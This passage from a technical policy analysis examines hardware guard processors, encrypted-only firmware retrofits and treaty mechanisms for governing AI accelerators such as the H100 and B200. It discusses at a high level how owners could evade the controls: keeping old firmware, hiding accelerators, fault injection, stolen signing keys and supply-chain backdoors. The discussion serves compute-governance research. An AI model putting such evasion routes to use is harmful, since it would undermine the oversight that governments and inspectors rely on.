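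It is difficult to decide how many approvers must sign an extension. With three approvers and a majority rule, any two could refuse to extend and make demands of the third. If one signature were enough, no approver could be pressured this way, but a state that had publicly agreed to stricter rules could secretly extend the old ones for a hidden data centre. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a guard processor that numbers everything it signs, so it cannot approve two conflicting versions for the same period. They leave the details to further research.

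Another option is to accept the veto. If advanced AI could endanger everyone, perhaps its development should continue only while all the major powers consent. The veto would be easier to accept if it covered accelerators used for research but not those running hospitals or power grids.

### A permanent baseline

The third reply is to limit what owners lose at expiry. Even without a current approval, a guard processor would always accept the baseline that Petrie and colleagues proposed, which limits only cluster size. Accelerators in a small group could exchange data freely, while traffic into and out of the group would have a low speed limit. The limit would apply to the average over several days, so owners could still load data at the start of a job and collect results at the end.

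With expiring link keys, the guard processor could keep a permanent right to issue keys for the host link and for, say, eight accelerators. Larger groups would need a current approval. An authority could then stop a large training run by refusing to renew its approval, but could not stop a company's smaller jobs. A power cut would no longer stop everything. Aarne and Petrie compare this permanent right to a bill of rights.

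It would also be a permanent gap in the controls. Eight accelerators can run a capable trained model, and an owner with thousands of such groups could serve it to many users. If the limit is too generous, an owner loses little when approval is withdrawn, and if it is too strict, the baseline protects almost nothing. Petrie and Aarne also warn that nobody could force owners to fix a security flaw in the baseline, because the right to run it would be irrevocable. Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline to be too difficult for the first flexHEG devices, so early versions would have to rely on offline delivery and shared approval.

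## Adding encrypted-only operation to deployed accelerators

Every accelerator now in use works without a guard processor. A manufacturer could release firmware that adds encrypted-only mode, in which an accelerator accepts no work and releases no data over an unencrypted link. The update's effect would depend on which circuits the chip already has and whether its owner installs it.

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to modify accelerators: building new hardware into the chip or board, retrofitting a separate component, changing the firmware, and changing the host's software. Firmware and software are the quickest to change, but they rely on the accelerator's existing security hardware. Encrypted-only mode on a deployed accelerator would need new firmware and a retrofitted guard processor.

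### What an update can change

New firmware can change an accelerator's start-up rules, its default mode and the certificates it accepts. On an H100, for example, it could require a guard processor's certificate during the key exchange and ignore requests to turn off confidential mode.

Updates can also improve how an accelerator handles keys. In August 2025, NVIDIA listed key rotation, which replaces session keys while a virtual machine is running, as unsupported on Blackwell and in Hopper's eight-accelerator mode. Users of that Hopper mode had to restart their virtual machines to get new keys. A guard processor that relied on expiring keys would need key rotation. New software could probably add it, since other Hopper modes already had it.

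An update cannot add fast encryption circuits. An accelerator without them could run AES on its general arithmetic circuits, but this would take time away from the model. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting NVLink would use 3% of an H100's capacity, but this is little evidence that the lost time would be small, because most of that capacity is in circuits that only multiply matrices.

A firmware update cannot add a fuse. If the designers left a spare one, new firmware could burn it to record the encrypted-only rule, but the start-up code in read-only memory and older firmware would not check it.

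If an accelerator lacks an identity key, adding one is just as hard. Every chip of a given model receives the same firmware file, so a key in that file would not distinguish one accelerator from another. The accelerator could generate its own key after the update, but without protected storage on the chip, the owner might be able to copy the key.

### Capability by chip generation

The table compares three NVIDIA generations with AMD's MI350 series. "Unclear" marks points that public descriptions do not appear to settle.

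| Accelerator | Encryption to the host | Encryption between accelerators | Identity key | Protection against older firmware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Yes, through staging buffers. No PCIe IDE | None in the eight-accelerator mode | Yes, in fuses | A stated goal, but the method is unclear |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Yes, through staging buffers. The chip also has PCIe IDE circuits | Yes, for up to eight accelerators | Yes, in fuses | A stated goal, but the method is unclear |
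| Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | Yes, but the use of PCIe IDE is unclear | Yes, for 72 accelerators | Supports attestation, but how it stores the key is unclear | Unclear |
| AMD MI350 series | Unclear | Yes, according to AMD | Yes, but how it stores the key is unclear | Unclear |

The last column matters most for an update that owners may not want. Nertney and Mandakolathur don't explain how NVIDIA's chips reject an old version.

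The AMD entries come from product literature, which gives little technical detail. AMD (2025) advertises that the MI350 series can "encrypt high-speed GPU communication". For the MI355X, AMD lists secure boot, secure updates and DICE, which derives a chip's identity from a built-in secret and a measurement of its firmware. AMD (2026) suggests combining the related MI350P card with its server CPUs for confidential AI. That implies some protection for data on the way to the accelerator, but not necessarily PCIe encryption.

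Chips of the same generation can also differ in capability. According to a reply in *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, the small Blackwell-based GB10 chip does not support confidential computing. An update programme would therefore need a list of individual products.

Newer accelerators may also need a different guard processor. Chips and Cheese's *AMD’s Instinct MI455X* reports that AMD's next accelerator replaces the PCIe link to the host with AMD's Infinity Fabric, which runs at 256 GB/s in both directions combined. A guard processor with a PCIe port would not fit that link, but it could still suit the older accelerators that a retrofit is meant to cover.

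### Late activation on the B200

Blackwell shows that a manufacturer can ship a capability in silicon and enable it later. NVIDIA advertises "inline protection" over NVLink for this generation, but early users of eight-accelerator B200 servers could not turn it on. One reported in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* that NVLink did not appear in a protected virtual machine with eight accelerators, and was told that a later release would enable it.

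The public record gives a fairly precise date:

- **August 2025.** NVIDIA declared the B200's confidential mode generally available, but with only one accelerator per virtual machine. It called this limit temporary.
- **9 October 2025.** NVIDIA's *Releases*, the version history of its attestation tools, added support for checking several Blackwell accelerators together. The mode itself still needed "an upcoming driver release".
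- **2 December 2025.** NVIDIA released a beta version of its 590 driver for Linux, according to the software site Linux Compatible.
- **18 December 2025.** A stable version followed, also according to Linux Compatible.
- **7 January 2026.** NVIDIA updated its deployment guide for Blackwell. The April edition, by Nertney (2026), in *Deployment Guide for Confidential Computing*, lists the B200's multi-accelerator mode as supported.
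- **3 March 2026.** The cloud company Corvex (2026) announced that it had encrypted NVLink working in production on B200 servers.

A user in the forum thread confirmed that eight B200s worked with the 590 driver and "full NVLink encryption", so the feature most likely arrived in December 2025, about four months after the single-accelerator mode.

Besides installing the driver, administrators had to run NVIDIA's Fabric Manager software and change one of its routing settings, according to Nertney. Owners had good reason to do this. Corvex, for example, could sell the encryption to its customers, and NVIDIA names Apple among the companies using its confidential computing.

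The owner could also still turn confidential mode off after the B200 update. An update that removed this choice would require similar work from the owner and have little benefit for a company running its own models.

### Why an owner could refuse

Only the manufacturer can sign an accelerator's firmware, so no regulator or outside engineer could release this update alone. Petrie and Aarne expect most firmware changes to need substantial help from chip designers. They add that other companies make some of the components around an accelerator, and changing those might not need the main designer's help. A network-card maker, for example, could build a guard processor without that help but could not make the accelerator reject unencrypted commands.

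An owner can choose not to install a signed update. NVIDIA's driver supplies the accelerator's main management firmware at start-up, so an owner who keeps the old driver also keeps the old firmware. Rollback protection does not prevent this, because a chip normally raises the minimum firmware version it accepts only when it installs an update. Once an accelerator had run the new firmware, it could permanently reject older versions, provided the update raised the minimum and the owner could not reset it.

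The owner therefore has to accept the update only once. Inspectors could watch technicians install it and check each accelerator's attestation report afterwards. This would work only for accelerators that the owner declared.

An offline data centre can also manage without updates for years. It would miss bug fixes and might eventually be unable to run new software, but a state with its own engineers could work around many of these problems. Offline licensing would impose a deadline, because a chip stops working unless it receives a fresh signed file. Petrie and Aarne think that new firmware might add such a check to existing accelerators, and that a regulator could make each licence depend on evidence of compliance. But the owner could refuse that firmware too.

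### Fitting and pairing a guard processor

The update would serve its purpose only once someone had fitted a guard processor. If the new firmware were installed first, the accelerator would stop working. Allowing unencrypted work until a guard processor arrived would avoid this, but the owner could then put off fitting one forever. It would be safer to install the guard processor, test its connection to the accelerator, and then load the firmware that makes the connection compulsory.

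On many servers, an inline guard would probably need a new adapter or circuit board. A guard processor that only issued NVLink keys would be easier to fit because the bulk traffic would not pass through it. Petrie and Aarne note that each tray in an NVL72 rack has eight slots for PCIe drives, some of which may be free. A key issuer in one of these slots could send keys to the accelerators in encrypted messages that the host would relay but could not read. This design is an inference, and it would work only if NVIDIA's software accepted keys from such a device. NVIDIA's documented encryption for Blackwell covers only eight accelerators, so the key issuer could not control a whole rack.

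Pairing would have to work without new fuses. The simplest method would be to accept any guard processor certified by an authority whose public key is in the signed firmware, but this method is also the most vulnerable to a stolen key.

A stricter method would use a signed file that names one accelerator and its approved guard processors. The host would supply the file at each start-up, and the accelerator would check the signature and confirm that the identification number in the file matched its own. The accelerator would also need a way to check that the file was current.

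Petrie and Aarne warn that a retrofitted component may be easier for attackers to disconnect than an integrated one, and that retrofits need extra supply-chain security. Encrypted-only firmware would reduce the first problem, since disconnecting the guard processor would leave the accelerator without keys. But if a chip's ports start open, an attacker might still use fault injection to skip the step that closes them.

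### Making the update attractive or compulsory

A manufacturer could bundle encrypted-only operation with features that owners want. B200 owners had to install a new driver to get NVLink encryption. A future driver could offer faster training or support for new models only on accelerators whose firmware enforces encrypted-only operation. This would appeal most to companies that depend on the latest software, but it would also give other owners a reason to postpone security fixes, which could leave their accelerators easier to attack.

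Customers could also pressure cloud companies to install the update. NVIDIA now offers a "Confidential Bare-Metal" option for AI developers that want to run models on dedicated machines without trusting the company that provides them. Such a developer could refuse to load its model weights until an attestation report showed that the machines were running the new firmware. A cloud company that refused the update would lose that developer's business. A developer that owned its machines would not face this pressure.

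Governments could require the update by law or make it a condition of buying new accelerators. For example, a company that wanted Rubin racks might first have to prove that it had updated its Hopper servers. A purchase condition gives a seller no leverage over a country that it already refuses to supply. Petrie and Aarne think retrofits could be especially important in such countries, where older accelerators may stay in use longer. The chips themselves might not prevent a retrofit, since NVIDIA's August 2025 notes list firmware for confidential mode on the H800 and H20, the Hopper versions it made for the Chinese market.

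A treaty could offer something in exchange for the update, such as access to new accelerators or the same restrictions on a rival's stock. Each side would still need a reliable count of the other's accelerators. If an owner of 100,000 H100s updated 80% of them and hid the rest, the hidden 20,000 would outnumber the 16,000 that Meta used to train Llama 3.

### How long new hardware would take

The alternative is to wait for accelerators with the necessary circuits built in. Petrie and Aarne estimate that these would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. The estimate adds two periods:

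- **Design and introduction: 1 to 4 years.** This is their rough guess for adding flexHEG hardware to all leading accelerator designs. NVIDIA does not publish its engineering schedules, but Petrie and Aarne cite reports that major changes take about three years from design to rollout.
- **Displacement: 2.7 to 3.9 years.** This figure comes from the research institute Epoch AI. It covers the time from the launch of a new generation until the old one is no longer useful for frontier development.

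The timeline starts when the manufacturer begins active work. If that happened in January 2027, the changeover would finish between about September 2030 and late 2034.

Petrie and Aarne's estimate of the second period depends on the total computing power in use continuing to grow quickly. If it doubled every year, the accelerators in use today would provide about 9% of the total after three and a half years. If it doubled every two years, their share would take seven years to fall that far. Petrie and Aarne accept that slower growth would lengthen the period, and they doubt that the present trend can continue far beyond 2030 because of the electricity it would require.

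Ansari cites an earlier estimate by Aarne and colleagues that development would take 18 months to 4 years and wide deployment another 4 years, or 5.5 to 8 years in total. This range overlaps with the flexHEG range but is only limited confirmation of it, because Aarne contributed to both.

An accelerator no longer used for frontier work can still pose risks. It can run finished models, and better training methods let the same hardware produce more capable ones. Ansari lists such efficiency gains among the main threats to governing AI through computing power. A state cut off from new accelerators might also keep using its old ones for important training runs long after other developers had replaced theirs.

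These delays are the best argument for a partial retrofit. If NVIDIA and the makers of guard processors could prepare one in a year, it would provide some protection for roughly three to seven years before new hardware replaced it. It would be most useful for cloud companies and developers that accept inspections, and on Blackwell it could cover NVLink as well as the host link. It would be much less effective against a state that kept undeclared accelerators on old firmware.

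Manufacturers could also build the circuits and fuses into their next accelerators before anyone agrees on the rules, as NVIDIA did with NVLink encryption on Blackwell, so that a later agreement would not have to wait for a new chip design. But if those accelerators worked normally until an update activated the restriction, their owners could refuse that update too. To prevent this, the chips would have to leave the factory with an activation deadline already set, and buyers would have to accept it before anyone had agreed on what the guard processors would enforce.

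## Whether an external processor is still needed

Link encryption works against rewiring only if the accelerator rejects unencrypted links, can authenticate its guard processor and protects its keys. A chip that can do all this could perhaps enforce the rules by itself, so the guard processor might increase the cost without improving security.

### The redundancy argument

Enforcing a licence is similar to enforcing encryption. An encrypted-only accelerator checks a signature with a stored public key before it opens a port, and it could check a regulator's signature on a licence in the same way. If its ports can stay closed until a guard processor supplies a key, they can also stay closed until a licence arrives.

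*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a fuller version, called compliance-locking. The accelerator signs certificates that record which code and data produced each result. Inspectors check the certificates and confirm compliance at regular intervals, and an accelerator that receives no confirmation slows itself down. This requires no extra chip on the wires. The accelerator is also a better source of information about its own work, because it can record operations as it performs them, while an outside chip has to infer them from commands and data.

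The extra chip has several drawbacks. If each accelerator had its own guard processor, manufacturers would have to make millions of them. One estimate put NVIDIA's H100 shipments for 2024 alone at 1.5 to 2 million. Petrie and Aarne expect an open guard processor design to take 10 to 40 person-years. The keys held in the guard processor would give attackers another target, and each guard processor that failed would stop a working accelerator.

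Dividing control over the rules doesn't necessarily require a second chip either. If governments don't want the accelerator's maker to set the rules, the accelerator could require several governments' signatures on the firmware that contains those rules. Advocates of the external processor therefore have to show that it offers something more.

### Keeping the accelerator's rule small

A refusal rule only decides whether to let a packet through, and it could stay the same for the accelerator's whole life. Governance rules are much longer and may change every month or quarter. Petrie and Aarne estimate that developing a common language for describing AI workloads, with a system to check the descriptions, would take about 20 person-years. Each later change could introduce a bug. If the rules run on a separate chip, those bugs cannot directly damage the accelerator's security.

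Flaws in an accelerator's circuits are also expensive, because manufacturers often cannot fix them once the chip is made. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* puts the cost of replacing four million H100s at $120 billion, or $30,000 each. In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues expected a guard processor to be cheap relative to an accelerator, so replacing a flawed one would cost much less. This favours putting as little governance logic as possible into the accelerator.

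A small rule is an advantage when fuses and fixed circuits enforce it and the guard processor can assess the work from the traffic it inspects. The advantage disappears if the maker's firmware can turn the rule off, because anyone with the maker's signing key could then remove a short rule as easily as a long one. The advantage also shrinks if the guard processor needs the accelerator's own operation counts, as it would if it only issued NVLink keys. The accelerator would then have to report accurate counts as well as block unencrypted traffic, and that is much harder to verify.

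### Letting outsiders inspect the guard processor

An accelerator's maker is unlikely to publish its full design. A guard processor can be smaller and simpler. Petrie and Aarne think its designers could publish its full design without revealing trade secrets, because it does not have to compete on speed. Inspectors could then compare the published design with scans of randomly chosen chips.

Petrie and Aarne also suggest building some or all of the guard processor from a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. An FPGA's regular structure makes unexpected additions easier to spot. Users can also choose among configurations that do the same job in different ways, so someone who hid a malicious circuit in the chip could not easily predict which signals would pass through that circuit.

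Publication can also attract more testing. In an interview for *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, one expert described a hardware security laboratory that does 90% of its attack testing on open-source systems, because they are easier to study and their developers tend to be more willing to make changes. This is only one anecdote, but that expert and another interviewee also suggested that hardware companies rarely ask leading laboratories to test their products.

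Inspectors could try to examine the accelerator in the same way. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that international inspectors review chip designs and confirm that a few randomly selected chips match them, perhaps many times during development. But an H100 has 80 billion transistors, so a full review would be far harder than checking a small guard processor. As a compromise, Petrie and Aarne suggest making the guard a separate, open block inside the accelerator. Inspectors could study that block closely, but they would still have to confirm that the rest of the chip could not bypass it.

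An external guard processor with encrypted links leaves much the same problem. Regardless of who made the accelerator, an audit can establish that the guard processor enforces the agreed rules and does not spy on the owner, but it cannot rule out a hidden command that makes the accelerator accept unencrypted work. If China suspected that the US government had ordered NVIDIA to include such a command, an open guard processor would not dispel that suspicion.

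IFP presents the interlock as a way to verify claims without trusting the rest of the hardware. This is reasonable if an enclosure keeps the owner away from the wires. But if encryption replaces the enclosure, everyone also has to trust the accelerator.

### Using one guard processor with several makes of accelerator

A shared guard processor could save work, because NVIDIA, AMD and Google would otherwise each have to build the governance rules into their own accelerators, and inspectors would have to check three versions. Each company would still have to build the refusal rule, pairing and key storage, but a single guard processor design would enforce the rest.

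The guard processor would still need some adaptation to each accelerator. For example, it would have to interpret the programs that each maker's chips run in order to count operations. Petrie and Aarne allow about four person-years for tools that translate accelerator programs into their common language. Accelerators also differ in their physical connections. The five that Wang and colleagues tested with one external controller all used PCIe, but NVLink is proprietary, and AMD is moving its link to the host away from PCIe.

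Encryption also limits which accelerators a guard processor can work with. Without encryption, the guard processor can treat the accelerator as a black box, so it might work with a chip that has no suitable security features. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a review of enforcement proposals, also suggests that external measures might cover chips without built-in security, but leaves open whether they would cover every case. With encryption, the accelerator has to reject unencrypted links. Its maker has to build in that feature, and can keep its products out of the scheme by declining to do so.

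A guard processor shared by several makes of accelerator is therefore most useful when all the main makers adopt the same standard. Even then, owners trying to escape the rules could buy the make with the weakest refusal rule. A single flaw in the shared guard processor could also expose every make.

### Requiring two chips to fail

Encrypted links do not by themselves force an attacker to defeat both the accelerator and the guard processor. If the accelerator fails to refuse unauthorized work, the owner can wire around the guard processor. If the guard processor fails, it may issue keys for forbidden work while the accelerator behaves exactly as designed. Using chips from different companies makes the same mistake less likely to appear in both, but a failure in either one is enough for an attacker.

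Suppose an owner has a 5% chance of defeating the accelerator's refusal rule and an independent 10% chance of defeating the guard processor. The chance of defeating at least one is

1 − (0.95 × 0.90) = 14.5%.

If the owner had less than a 14.5% chance of defeating an accelerator that enforced all the rules itself, that accelerator would be safer than a design with a second chip. The case for a second chip therefore depends on how much harder it is to secure the full set of rules inside an accelerator than a small refusal rule.

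Petrie and Aarne describe an arrangement in which defeating one guard processor is not enough. Three guard processors from different manufacturers run the same instructions, and the system acts on the majority result. If the owner has an independent 10% chance of defeating each one, the chance of defeating at least two is 2.8%. Including a 5% chance of defeating the accelerator, the total risk falls from 14.5% with one guard processor to about 7.7% with three. More guard processors could never bring it below 5%, because the owner could still attack the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne also warn that extra guard processors may make it easier for one compromised chip to sabotage the accelerator.

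To reduce the remaining 5%, the accelerator would need another check of its own, such as the licence-checking blocks that Petrie proposed. An owner who got around the guard processor would then still need a licence. A second check protects well against an accidental flaw in the first, but the same company would design both the refusal rule and the licence blocks. Ansari considers supply-chain compromise the more serious threat from nation states, because a backdoor added during design, packaging or manufacture can affect a whole production run. A backdoor in the accelerator could disable both checks, even if another company made the guard processor.

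The second company helps more when accelerators have to work together, because other guard processors can reject data from an accelerator without one. But a state could still unlock a whole cluster if all its accelerators shared one exploitable flaw.

### Separate and built-in trusted platform modules

Designers of personal computers have faced a similar choice. A trusted platform module (TPM) is a security component that stores keys and records the software a computer loads at start-up. It can release the key to an encrypted disk only if that record matches the expected one. Some TPMs are separate chips on the motherboard, while others are firmware running on a processor inside the computer's main chips.

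The weakness of a separate TPM is its connection to the CPU. In March 2019 the security researcher Denis Andzakovic showed that someone with physical access could read a disk key from that connection with cheap equipment. The TPM protected the key in storage but sent it to the CPU unencrypted. Requiring a PIN at start-up prevents this attack on a stolen computer, because the TPM does not release the key without the PIN.

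The current TPM standard also supports encrypted sessions, in which the TPM and the software on the CPU encrypt sensitive parts of their messages, but not all software used them. Linux added encryption and integrity checks for its own TPM traffic in version 6.10, released in July 2024. Encrypted sessions resemble link encryption, but they protect short messages rather than a fast data connection.

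A built-in TPM has no exposed wires of this kind, but it can have other flaws. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites 2020 work by Moghimi and colleagues, in which a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's TPM. Intel's version was firmware, and the time it took to sign depended on secret values. By timing many signatures, the researchers could calculate the private key. Intel released a firmware fix in November 2019, when the researchers disclosed the problem.

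The same researchers found a timing flaw in a TPM from STMicroelectronics, even though it was a separate chip and had passed a formal security certification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also reports one expert's view that security researchers have broken every dedicated security module they have obtained. It still describes separate devices as easier to secure than AI chips, because their designers can choose trusted suppliers and prioritize security over speed.

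The built-in alternative has a mixed record too. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. The count is weak evidence of how serious the flaws were, but it suggests that moving the security processor into a larger chip would remove exposed wires while placing it in a more complicated system.

TPMs are an imperfect precedent for guard processors. A TPM answers requests from the CPU and does not inspect everything the CPU sends. Its owner also usually wants the protection. An owner trying to escape a guard processor would control the software at the host's end, so encrypting messages to that software would not help, and the accelerator itself has to hold the other key.

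### Putting the guard inside the package

The guard could instead be part of the accelerator die, or a chiplet (a small separate chip) beside it in the same package. Petrie and Aarne say that signals that stay on a chip are much harder to alter than signals on a circuit board, and that a guard on the die has better access to the accelerator's data. They say the manufacturer could also seal the accelerator and guard together at an early stage.

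The objections to building the guard into the accelerator are mostly practical. The accelerator's maker has to do much of the work, each design may need years of preparation, and existing accelerators cannot benefit. Spreading the guard's circuits across the accelerator would make them harder to disable, but also harder to audit or reuse. Space near the accelerator die is tight, and extra circuits there can slow access to memory.

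A guard chiplet might avoid one of the main problems with an encrypted external link. If every data connection leaving the package had to pass through the chiplet, an owner would have no outside wires to reroute around it. The accelerator would not need to refuse unencrypted traffic, and its internal workings could again be a black box. However, the chiplet would have to carry NVLink traffic at full speed, and inspectors would have to confirm that the die had no other route out of the package, including its test connections. This assessment is an inference from the interlock design.

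Someone could still steal accelerator dies before they reach the packaging plant. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging used for leading accelerators and that no alternative matches its scale. At least while that remains true, a thief would struggle to turn bare dies into working accelerators.

The guard could also be placed in the high-bandwidth memory. Memory makers are trying to add processors to these chips, which currently have little or no programmable computing ability. According to Petrie and Aarne, a processor there could read a model's state and recheck a sample of the accelerator's calculations. It could also be moved between accelerator designs more easily than most other components. Only three companies make this memory, and NVIDIA is not one of them, so a different company could supply the guard even though it would be inside the package.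 If the guard could block access to the memory, it could prevent the accelerator from running a large model.

Encryption removes much of the expected advantage of an external guard processor, which was that it could be introduced sooner than any of these designs. A strong refusal rule requires fuses and circuits that the accelerator's maker has to include before manufacture, so this approach would also have to wait for new accelerators. A maker that is already redesigning its accelerator could consider adding a guard chiplet in the same generation.

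Designers can start work before deciding whether an external processor is still needed. Petrie and colleagues recommend developing an open-source guard that manufacturers could use either as a separate chip or as part of a larger one. Engineers could test it on boards, then move the proven design into the package.

### Four arrangements compared

The table compares the four main options. Its entries are inferences from the published designs. All four options also depend on the people who can change the rules.

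| Arrangement | What has to be trustworthy | What outsiders can audit | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator only | The accelerator's security circuits, firmware and operation counts, and its maker | The parts that the maker publishes, plus samples of a very complex chip | A flaw or backdoor in the accelerator, or a stolen signing key |
| External guard, no encryption | The guard processor and the enclosure around both chips | The whole guard processor, and the enclosure during inspections | Opening the enclosure and rewiring the board, a diverted accelerator, or a flaw in the guard processor |
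| External guard with encryption | The guard processor, and the accelerator's refusal rule, pairing and key storage | The whole guard processor, and the refusal circuits if the maker publishes them | A failure in either chip, a stolen key, or a backdoor in the accelerator |
| Guard inside the package | The guard, the packaging plant, and the absence of another route out of the accelerator | The guard's design, and sample packages that inspectors cut open | Altering circuits inside the package, a hidden connection, or a flaw in the guard |

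The redundancy argument is persuasive for a domestic regulator that trusts the accelerator's maker, because the maker could enforce simple rules on the chip and a second processor would add little. Ansari suggests starting with accelerators' existing performance counters where cloud providers cooperate. These counters are the cheapest option but the easiest for a hostile owner to manipulate, because firmware can access them.

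For international agreements, Ansari prefers a guard processor in a protected enclosure. This design gives designers one boundary to defend, instead of security blocks spread across the chip. Ansari does not consider encrypted links when comparing these designs. Encryption would better protect the enclosure against rewiring, but security would then also depend on the accelerator.

An external guard processor without encryption might be enough where inspectors are always present. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime that keeps every accelerator in a monitored facility, with cameras, power measurements and the ability to cut the electricity. Inspectors could stop an owner who began to rewire boards. But if the owner expelled them, anyone who opened the enclosures could reach the unencrypted wires.

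The external guard with encryption suits the narrower case where governments trust the accelerator's maker to build a small refusal circuit correctly, perhaps after inspecting the circuit, but not to write or enforce the rules. They would also need a reason to keep the guard replaceable, such as frequent changes in what it has to check. If they suspected the maker of hiding a way past the refusal circuit, they would need either a guard inside the package, under their inspection, or accelerators from a maker they trusted.
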